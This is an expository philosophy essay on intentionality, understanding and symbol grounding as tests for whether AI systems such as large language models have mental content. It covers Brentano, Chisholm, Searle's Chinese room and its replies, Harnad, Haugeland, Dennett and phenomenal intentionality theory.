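# Intentionality and Understanding as Tests for Mental Content in Artificial Systems

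## What do intentionality and understanding mean, and what would each test?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of dogs is about dogs, but a puddle is not about anything. Since the late nineteenth century, many philosophers have held that this property distinguishes minds from everything else. More recently, they have used it, along with the looser notion of understanding, to ask whether an artificial system has thoughts of its own or only produces output that people interpret as thoughts. The debate now centres on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

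### Aboutness

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who in 1874 sought a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. He proposed that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, has "direction toward an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides his position into three theses: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. "Brentano's thesis" now usually refers to the third, that intentionality is the mark of the mental.

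In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane argues that by "inexistence" Brentano meant in 1874 that the object of a thought exists in the act of thinking it, not that the object doesn't exist. Brentano believed at the time that natural science studies only appearances, which exist only in the mind, so the question of how a thought can be about a real or unreal thing outside it did not come up. By 1911 he had changed his view, writing that the thinker must exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all." English-speaking philosophers mostly took up this later idea.

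The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned it into a claim about sentences. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are no honest men, but he cannot sit in a tub unless there is a tub. Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, built a rough criterion on that contrast, and five years later Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, gave three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence intentional:

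- It contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it doesn't. ("Diogenes looked for an honest man.")
- It contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. ("James believes there are tigers in India.")
- Swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make it false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, though he was the same man.

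Brentano's thesis then becomes the claim that we never need sentences of this kind to describe the merely physical world, but that we need either these sentences or some special vocabulary, which we would have no use for elsewhere, to describe believing and wanting.

One of Chisholm's examples is a cash register. People may say that it knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but they can replace that remark with a description of which keys someone presses and which slip comes out, without losing any meaning. He thought that no such replacement was possible when a man takes something to be a deer. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they are like the cash register or the man in this respect. The existence of a complete physical description won't settle the question, because a physicalist will say that one exists for a brain too.

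Aboutness also brings the possibility of error. In Chisholm's example, a German speaker named Karl sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" If we define what "Hund" means for Karl as whatever would get him to say yes, the fox counts as a Hund and Karl has made no mistake, which is plainly wrong. We could repair the definition by saying that the word covers whatever meets the condition Karl *believes* a thing to meet when he says yes, but that relies on belief, which the definition was supposed to do without. The same difficulty applies to any machine. A state of the machine is about dogs only if the machine can be right or wrong about them, and a tendency for dogs to trigger the state is not enough for that.

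### Two words that are easy to confuse with it

Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from acting on purpose. An intention to go to the shop has intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and hatreds. Someone's fear of a spider is about the spider, even though they did not decide to be afraid. So whether a chatbot's states are about anything is a separate question from whether it means to do what it does.

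Intensionality, with an *s*, is a term from logic and applies to words and sentences. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, so they have the same extension, but they differ in meaning and so in intension. A sentence is intensional if swapping expressions like these can change whether it is true. Chisholm's marks are mostly marks of intensionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons against treating them as a definition of aboutness. Statements of natural law are intensional, although a law of nature does not seem to be directed at anything in Brentano's sense. Conversely, a state can be about something even when the sentence reporting it is not intensional. Anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, since they were one man, so swapping the names does not change whether the report is true, though the seeing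 was surely of something. So even if we can only describe a program in intensional sentences, that alone does not show that its states are about anything.

### Content, vehicle and attitude

The content of a state is what it represents, for example that it is raining. The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing neurons or a pattern of numbers in a network. "It is raining" and "Es regnet" are different vehicles with the same content.

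A propositional attitude is a state that relates a subject to a content of this sort. A farmer can believe, hope or fear that it will rain, and the content is the same each time. Elizabeth Anscombe used an example that shows the difference an attitude makes. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he should change what is in the basket, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match it, the detective should change the list. Belief is like the detective's list, and desire is like the shopper's. Finding that a state inside a machine has a content would therefore not show whether the state works as a belief, a desire or neither.

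A belief about rain is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "rain" on a page is different. Other people might have used those four letters for snow, or for nothing, and as Chisholm put it, a word designates something only if people use it to. Philosophers say that the belief has original intentionality and the printed word has derived intentionality, borrowed from the minds that use it. (Daniel Dennett, among others, denies that there is any sharp line here.)

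Authors also use the terms slightly differently. The machine-learning researcher Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, requires two things of "intrinsic" intentionality: that it not depend on outside interpretation, and that the state have meaning for the subject who is in it. In his example, a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C when it is really 15°C has malfunctioned without making a mistake. A state could meet the first requirement but not the second. Perhaps a state in an insect's brain is about a fly without anyone's interpreting it, yet means nothing to the insect. Original intentionality, as ordinarily defined, requires only independence from interpreters.

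### Understanding

A reader who learns from a magazine that electrons have spin, and believes it, has a true belief about electrons. But the same reader may be unable to say what spin is, how anyone would measure it, or what follows from it. People can have beliefs about quantum mechanics and hardly understand it.

Understanding a subject comes in degrees, depending on how well a person can explain what they believe, draw consequences from it, and notice when a new claim doesn't fit. It requires content, since nobody understands electrons without having thoughts about them, but a person can have such thoughts while understanding little about electrons. So when a chatbot garbles its explanation of spin, this counts against its understanding physics but is only weak evidence about whether its states have content.

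"Understanding" can also mean knowing what a sentence means, as when someone understands Chinese. This sense is much closer to content, because a reader who attaches no content to a sentence has not understood it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn that researchers use words like "understanding" and "reasoning" in different ways and risk talking past one another. For example, "language models don't understand" can mean that they attach no meaning to any word, or that their grasp of many subjects is shallow. Evidence that their grasp is shallow is not evidence that they attach no meaning to any word.

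### Three questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it prints "The capital of France is Paris." We can ask:

1. Do these words, as the chatbot's output, mean anything?
2. Do any of the system's internal states represent anything, such as Paris or its being the capital?
3. Does the system believe that Paris is the capital of France?

Whether a system's output means something and whether the system believes anything are questions that can have different answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that stores all possible exchanges in a giant database and replies to each remark by looking up the matching string. It could print the same sentence about Paris. On one natural view, the sentence would have its usual meaning, because English speakers have given those words their meaning. Yet apart from the stored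 words themselves, nothing in the look-up seems to represent France, and it would be odd to say that the database believes anything. Real language models work differently from Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But the imaginary case still shows that we can't infer belief from meaningful output alone.

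Suppose that a user tells the chatbot to play a character who is bad at geography, and it prints "The capital of France is Lyon." The sentence is false, but some internal state might still carry the correct information and shape the rest of the conversation. Whether the system then believes that the capital is Paris depends on what belief requires. Perhaps it does if belief requires only a stored representation that affects behaviour, but we would need to know much more if belief requires a stable commitment that holds up however the user words the question. A representation can also fall well short of belief. For example, a network may track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but it would be strange to say that the network believes the subject is plural.

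One can even answer the third question without answering the second. Some philosophers think that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, so they would not need to look inside it.

### What a test consists of

A philosophical test for any of these things consists of a condition and evidence about whether a given system meets it. A condition is necessary for belief if nothing can believe without meeting it, and sufficient if whatever meets it believes. Failing a necessary condition therefore rules a system out, while meeting one leaves the question open. Meeting a sufficient condition shows that the system believes, but a system that fails it might still believe.

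A sceptic can dispute either the condition a test sets or the evidence that a system meets it. Descartes claimed that no machine could arrange words to give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. If he was right, giving fitting answers would be enough to show that the speaker was more than a machine. A sceptic about a chatbot can challenge the evidence by saying that its answers are not fitting enough, or reject the condition by saying that giving fitting answers never required a mind.

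Keshet's recent test sets a necessary condition for moral responsibility. He argues that a responsible agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own. He says language models lack both and are therefore not fit subjects of praise or blame. Someone could reject the condition and still agree with everything he says about language models. Much of his evidence comes from how these systems work, particularly what their developers train them to do. He writes that the training objective captures statistical regularities in language use and not truth conditions. He concludes that a model's competence comes from pattern recognition "rather than any grasp of meaning," but whether that follows depends on what the training does.

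### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token in its input into a vector, a long row of numbers. At first the vector for a given word is generic. The network then passes the vectors through many layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from the other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy," attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". From the final vectors the network computes a probability for each possible next token, given the ones before:

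P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the network should give the token "be" a high probability. To write a whole answer, software picks a token from the network's probability distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Keshet is right that such a random draw is not a choice, but it is only the last step, and the interesting question is what determined the probabilities.

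The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part influences the next. In pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on responses that people have ranked, so that it is more likely to give helpful and honest answers. They also train many current models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers can then connect a model to tools, databases and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps, and they call the result an agent.

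"It only predicts tokens" is a fair description of the pretraining objective but a poor one of what a trained model has learned. Millière and Buckner call the move from one to the other the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores later training, which optimises for things other than the next token, and that it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. A student who studies only to pass an exam may learn the subject or just a few tricks, and we can't tell which from the student's motive.

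Subject-verb agreement is a well-studied example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model must rate "are" as more likely than "is". The training objective isn't defined in terms of subjects or verbs, and a crude rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" would often work, though it fails here. Ahuja and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, trained models only on text in which the verb stood next to its subject. The models still got agreement right when many words separated the two. Lasri and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a related model trained to fill in masked words rather than predict the next token. When they erased information about grammatical number from BERT's internal activations, its agreement got worse. Training BERT to guess words, without explicit instruction in grammar, had produced an internal sensitivity to number that it used for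 agreement.

This result concerns grammar and does not show that any model grasps what its words mean. It does undercut Keshet's argument that the training objective implies an absence of meaning, at least when that argument stands on its own. He also relies on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad about symbols and their grounding, which do not depend on the training objective, so this result does not affect them.

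The training objective also does not guarantee that a model has learned anything deep. A model trained on thousands of chess games can be expected to produce plausible moves, and it may answer a question about Paris correctly only because the sentence appeared many times in the data. Mathematicians can prove, before any training, that a given architecture cannot perform certain computations unless someone modifies it or changes how it runs. Such proofs do not settle most of the disputed capacities, and the only way to find out about those is to experiment on the trained model.

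## Can a system that only manipulates symbols understand them?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. If he is right, no experiment could show that a trained model understands language merely because it runs its program. His target was what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind.

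### The room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but most people would say he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had a stored "script" of what people generally know about restaurants.

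Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, then a third with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and from outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

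Searle is doing everything the computer does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later explanation: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have." He says the computer's understanding of the stories is zero, not partial like his understanding of German.

### The argument without the story

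We can also state the argument in four lines:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols that the machine identifies by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. What makes something the belief that it is raining is what it represents, not its shape.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

All three premises are in the 1980 paper, though Searle doesn't number them there. Most of the dispute is about the third, which philosophers often put as "syntax does not suffice for semantics". The story is meant to support this premise. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. The man runs the program but doesn't understand Chinese, so running it isn't enough.

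The third premise can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that the rules for rearranging marks don't determine what the marks mean. This is much easier to accept, because the same marks and rules can usually be interpreted in more than one way, for example as a chess game or as the movements of two armies. The stronger reading is about running programs, which are physical processes in which some states cause others. On this reading, running a program can never give such a process content.

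Searle also claims that the formal properties of a program have no causal powers except to produce the next step when the machine is running. Any other powers, he says, belong to the hardware, and the same program could always run on hardware that lacks them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and some small stones, and Searle finds it obvious that such a computer could not understand a story. This is less obvious to anyone who thinks understanding depends on having the right organisation, so Searle needs the Chinese room thought experiment to persuade them.

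### Does anything in the room understand Chinese?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. People who give this reply can accept the first two premises. They deny that the man's ignorance supports the third, and if they think the program makes the system understand, they also deny the third premise itself.

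This seems right as an objection to the original story. The man does the work of a computer's processor, and nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese by itself. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. The philosopher Vincent Müller makes the same point in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), which he wrote some years before posting it online. He argues that it "does not follow" from the man's lack of understanding that the whole system lacks it too.

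Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

If a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language, it doesn't follow that nothing in him understands it, because something can be true of a process he carries out without being true of him. An emulator, a program that lets one computer run software written for another, can carry out every step of an old chess program although its own code contains nothing about chess. A programmer who wanted to know why the queen moved would have to look at the chess program. Similarly, if someone asks the man in Chinese whether he has had lunch, the rules might lead him to write that he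 had noodles at noon, when he has eaten nothing all day and doesn't understand the question. His own beliefs about lunch play no part in that answer. If anything in him believes what the Chinese answers express, it isn't the part of him that speaks English, so his sincere statement in English that he doesn't understand Chinese can't show whether anything else in him does.

Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, and replies that they are nothing like each other. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man notices as he follows the rules, and the dispute is over whether the process has any content that he doesn't notice.

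Searle has a stronger point when he asks why we should believe in the second subsystem at all. The only reason given is that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, and his opponents can't just assume that this is enough. If it were, he says, we might have to say that his stomach understands, since it also processes information under some description. I don't think the stomach is a good comparison, because nobody has described a stomach as answering questions about restaurants, but his demand for a reason is fair. Müller concludes that we need to explain how a system could understand Chinese when its symbol manipulator does not. So the room does not prove the third premise, and pointing to the whole system does not refute it.

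### Robots and simulated brains

According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it controlled a body with a television camera and limbs, so that it could see, walk about and hammer nails. Searle points out that anyone who argues this has already given up strong AI, because if the robot understands because of its contact with the world, the program was not enough by itself. A defender of the robot reply can therefore accept all three premises and deny only that the conclusion applies to a machine that is more than a program.

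Searle still rejects the robot reply. He imagines the man from the room inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms. The man doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Müller says the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese". The objection to the original story also applies here, perhaps with more force, because the camera and motors are outside the man and he can't internalise them by memorising them.

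The brain simulator reply is an objection to the third premise, at least for one kind of form. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. According to this reply, if the speaker understands the story, the machine must too. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The pipes produce answers in Chinese, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's causal power to produce intentional states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this view, arguing that a simulation reproduces the formal structure of a phenomenon without realising the phenomenon itself.

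A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, but a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. The argument therefore depends on whether understanding is more like rain or like chess. Searle would say that a computer's moves count as chess only because we interpret them that way, just as he says that a computer which prints "4" does not know that "4" means 4. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the premise that the rainstorm example was supposed to help establish.

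Searle doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, though he later tied it closely to consciousness. He treats that as an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. He counts people as machines, and he allows that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think too. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) separated the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether it could think just by virtue of implementing a program, and he answered no only to the second.

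### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion and tried to work out what the symbols were missing. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of symbols we look up leads only to more symbols, and we never learn what any of them means. Someone who already has a language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. But Harnad thinks nobody could learn a *first* language this way, and he says a purely symbolic computer is more like the first-language learner.

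By this standard, Searle's man starts with advantages that the computer lacks. Müller points out in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), another of his older papers, that the man understands the instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and can want to learn it.

Harnad's question is how the meanings of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, when they seem to depend on the meanings in our heads. He suggests building up from the senses:

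1. The system forms what he calls iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. It can compare these to tell one horse from another.
2. It filters them down to the features that reliably separate horses from everything else it might confuse with them. He calls the result a categorical representation, and the name "horse" attaches to it. It must learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad proposed neural networks as a way to do so.
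3. It combines names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes. Someone who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

Only some words need their own link to the senses, since others can be defined from them, as "zebra" can from "horse" and "stripes". A device that prints "horse" whenever a horse appears has such a link, but it doesn't yet mean "this is a horse", because it can't combine the word with others to make different claims. The test is whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad admits that even passing it wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning.

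Harnad would accept that a robot that could do all this had grounded symbols, while Searle would say that its program still adds no understanding. But Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker against Harnad. The man in the robot gets the camera's signals as Chinese characters, so something else has already turned them into symbols. In Harnad's scheme, most of the interesting processing happens before that point and isn't symbolic. Müller, however, argues that symbol manipulation can't produce intentions even when the system interacts causally with its surroundings. If he is right, connecting a system to the world doesn't remove Searle's problem.

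### When nobody wrote the rules

A language model has no rule book for Chinese. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) contrasts language models with SOAR, an older system that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. A language model represents information as vectors, and nothing in its architecture or training explicitly encourages it to use symbols. One might therefore think the Chinese room argument no longer applies.

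But Searle says that his argument covers any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The brain simulator reply was already about a network. A language model's computation is mostly multiplication and addition, which the man could do by hand, with a table of weights in place of the rule book, without learning any Chinese. A model with ten billion weights needs roughly twenty billion operations for each token, which would take him more than 600 years at one operation a second. Premises 1 and 3 are about computation of any kind, so if they are true of Schank's program, they are also true of a network.

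*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), a text for physicists on neural networks, applies the story to these networks. The room follows explicit rules and a network relies on learned weights, but the text counts both as rule-based processing without understanding. Applying the story to networks gives no new reason to believe the third premise, and the same objections apply. If anything, the systems reply looks better here. If a network represents horses, it may do so through a pattern across thousands of numbers, and the man, who sees one number at a time, would have no reason to notice it.

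One of Searle's claims does depend on the programs he had in mind. He says any intentionality a computer appears to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it. This is plausible for Schank's program, whose programmers chose symbols to stand for facts about restaurants, but nobody chose the vectors in a language model. Keller and Eisenmann report evidence that some artificial neurons activate for specific concepts and that models contain circuits that support multi-step reasoning. If these internal states mean something, it isn't because programmers decided what each should stand for. It doesn't follow that these states have content of their own, since they may have none.

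Harnad's problem, as he defines it, is about a narrower class of systems. His symbol systems follow explicit rules, which are themselves strings of symbols, and their parts combine according to a formal syntax. He denied that the neural networks of his day met this definition, and he even listed freedom from the grounding problem among their advantages. But the networks in his proposal learned from sensory input. A model that learns only from text is in much the same position as the person with the dictionary, whatever it does internally. Harnad added in a footnote that access to the entire body of Chinese literature would not help, which sounds a lot like an objection to pretraining. (Philosophers now discuss a version of the worry for learned vectors, the vector grounding problem.)

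### Text, images, tools and bodies

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists two recent reformulations of the Chinese room. In the first, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two people writing to each other, but it has never seen the things they write about. In the second, someone tries to learn Thai in a library that contains only Thai text. Both are closer to Harnad's dictionary than to Searle's room, because the learner lacks contact with the world.

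One reply to these stories is that text is more than form. People write "smoke" near "fire" partly because fires produce smoke, so the world helps cause the patterns a model learns. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that "the right co-occurrence patterns that are caused in the right way" may be all that a model's outputs need to be grounded. It offers this as an idea to take seriously and doesn't claim to have worked out the details. Because the proposal depends on how the patterns were caused, which is not part of a program's form, it could be correct even if Searle's third premise is true.

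*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view. It distinguishes grounding through the senses and the body, through reliable channels of information from the world, and through taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons. It argues that language models achieve none of these and instead get around the problem by working on text that people have already grounded. On this view, models can't add to that grounding, and they lose some of it when they make things up. A model's answer about Paris could still have its ordinary meaning, even though the model hasn't grounded any of its words. I find this more convincing for a model that learns only from text than for one with a camera, which is a channel of information that doesn't pass through anyone's writing.

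Many current models take in images and sound. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the models turn these into tokens. Almost exactly the same thing happens to the camera's signals in Searle's robot, and he would call the result more symbols that the system doesn't understand. For Harnad, it would matter whether the model had learned features that let it pick out horses. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) treats it as an open question whether such "superficial" sensory input is enough to reproduce how human language depends on the body. If large amounts of text turned out to be enough, that would suggest that the body matters less to language than many theorists think.

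Some evidence suggests that learning without seeing leaves gaps in a model's knowledge. In one classic puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes that it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the person seeing the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues (2025) later corrected many of these errors by stating outright what follows from such changes. The errors therefore came partly from missing knowledge that people get by looking, though words could supply much of it. Harnad did suggest that grounding might improve performance, but Searle's argument is unaffected because it allows for a machine that answers perfectly.

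Learning from success and failure may do more to give symbols meaning than extra senses can. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes artificial agents that developed their own signals for a shared task, and lost reward when they miscommunicated. It compares the man in the room to agents that used symbols whose meanings the experimenter had fixed. But it claims that the signals the agents developed are about features of the task "for the agents themselves", though not in Searle's full sense. The reward at least makes it possible for a signal to be wrong, which is necessary for it to be about something. Searle could reply that the man might also calculate the rewards and adjust his rules to fit them, without learning what the signals were about.

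Tools make it harder to say which system we are asking about. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs its tools and passes back the results. Someone who gives the systems reply on behalf of such an agent has to say whether the model alone understands, or the model together with its harness and perhaps its tools. The book also covers vision-language-action models, which extend the approach to physical action, as in robots. A robot run by one is much closer to what Harnad asked for than a chatbot is. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with thoughts, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he said we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy" once we learned that a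 formal program accounted for its behaviour.

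## What would make a system's intentionality its own?

Searle, who calls a well-behaved robot a dummy, can grant that its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but he denies that they mean anything to the robot. He thinks human thoughts are different, because a person's thought about a hamburger would be about a hamburger even if nobody else ever interpreted it. Philosophers disagree about where this difference could come from, and some deny that it exists.

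### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "original intentionality" in *Semantic engines* (1981), while asking what a computer might lack. A semantic engine, in his sense, is a machine that moves symbols around by formal rules, and whose symbols consistently make sense under some interpretation. Critics often say that such a machine wouldn't understand anything, however well it behaved, because some further ingredient is missing. Haugeland compared this to saying that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, whatever it tasted like. The missing ingredient might be consciousness, caring about anything, or original intentionality, which the machine would lack if its symbols, like smoke signals, meant something only because people gave them a meaning.

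Haugeland doubted that this objection would work. If we leave out divine inspiration, he argued, original intentionality must depend on a thing's structure and on how it tends to behave in its surroundings. A book pays no attention to the words on its pages, which is one reason we credit the opinions in it to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when the evidence went against them. He found it hard to see why those opinions wouldn't be the robot's own.

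The derived meaning of a machine's symbols can also depend on more than an interpreter's whim. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of arithmetical marks such as "84−1×5=", which are nonsense on the usual reading. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings among the fifteen different marks, and most of them also produce nonsense. But on one of them the string reads "8 − 4 = 3 + 1", and the machine's other outputs come out true as well. Anyone who finds that reading has learned something about the machine, though this doesn't show that the marks mean anything to the machine.

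In a joint encyclopedia article, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe the usual reason for thinking that something has original intentionality, meaning aboutness that doesn't derive from anything else. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who know about Napoleon use them to communicate. If those people's thoughts were about Napoleon only because someone else interpreted them that way, the interpreter's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on. Whether this series went on forever or formed a circle, the aboutness would have no source. So it seems that something must have original intentionality.

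This regress argument doesn't tell us what has underived content. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, attributes it to thoughts, but notes that someone could say instead that thoughts get their content from language. Language would then have the underived content. The argument also doesn't rule out that a machine could have it.

The argument also assumes that whatever lends aboutness must already have it. David Sanford gave a parallel argument, which Dennett has also used, that there are no mammals: every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there can't have been infinitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. The mistake is to expect a sharp first case, when mammals came gradually from ancestors that were not quite mammals. Aboutness might also have come gradually from things that had none, and then no first lender would be needed.

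### Searle and consciousness

Searle's answer is that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, much as stomachs produce digestion. He calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thirsty man, for example, wants a drink whatever anyone says about him. The French sentence "J'ai soif", by contrast, means that the speaker is thirsty only because French speakers use it that way. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively, because the lawn doesn't want anything. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and doesn't count it as intentionality.

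In the early 1990s he tied intrinsic intentionality to consciousness with what he called the connection principle. It says that a state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thought presents its object in a particular way. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, if he has never heard of H₂O, though they are the same stuff.
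2. Facts about neurons and behaviour don't by themselves fix which way the thought presents it. Whatever gets the man water also gets him H₂O.
3. When a thought is conscious, the way it presents its object is part of how things seem to the thinker.
4. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing there except neurons and what they can cause. So it can be a belief about water, as opposed to H₂O, only because it can cause a conscious thought of that kind.

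The second step is the questionable one, because people who think of water differently do behave differently, at least across enough situations. A man who wants water but knows no chemistry will walk past a bottle labelled "H₂O", while a chemist will pick it up. Searle would reply that this behaviour is only evidence of how the man thinks of water, and that his thinking of it that way does not consist in such behaviour. But a functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, says that thinking of water in a particular way does consist in differences of this kind, and Searle needs a further argument against that view.

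### Does only experience make content definite?

Phenomenal intentionality theorists hold that the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience, from what it is like to see, hear or think something. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who defended the view in 2002, pointed out that we can't describe what it is like to see a red ball on a table without mentioning that something appears to be on a table. They thought the same was true of thinking. Someone who hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" may first take it to be about going to see relatives and then about relatives who come to stay, and the experience changes even though the sounds are the same.

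The phenomenal intentionality theorists' argument about definiteness starts from how much the physical facts seem to leave open. Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if we take high to mean "true", but it computes "or" if we take high to mean "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading. W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about people. If a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit part", since the two always turn up together. Yet when you think about a rabbit, you seem to know that you're not thinking about rabbit parts. The theorists argue that if there is a definite answer about what you're thinking of, and the physical and functional facts don't provide it, then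 experience must provide it.

One can deny that there is always a definite answer. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met has been methane, but they know no chemistry. Then they come across acetylene, another explosive gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and call that glug too. Dennett says that even the tribe couldn't tell us whether this is a mistake, because no fact settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that general sort.

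It is also unclear how experience could do better. Anyone who has an experience of a rabbit also has an experience of rabbit parts. The difference between thinking of a rabbit and thinking of its parts seems to show in what a person does next, such as whether they count one thing or several. Quine replied that we could reinterpret the person's counting words as well, but then we could presumably also reinterpret their descriptions of the experience. Saul Kripke, in his book on Wittgenstein, presents a sceptic who argues that no feeling or mental image can fix how a word applies to cases its user has never considered. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can answer that experience, unlike a picture, doesn't need interpreting, but this comes close to restating their view.

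### Aboutness without awareness

People believe many things they aren't thinking about. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although they have no experience of believing it. Searle's principle easily allows for this, because the sleeper can wake up and have the thought. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can say much the same, or they can say that the sleeper's belief isn't strictly about anything until it becomes conscious.

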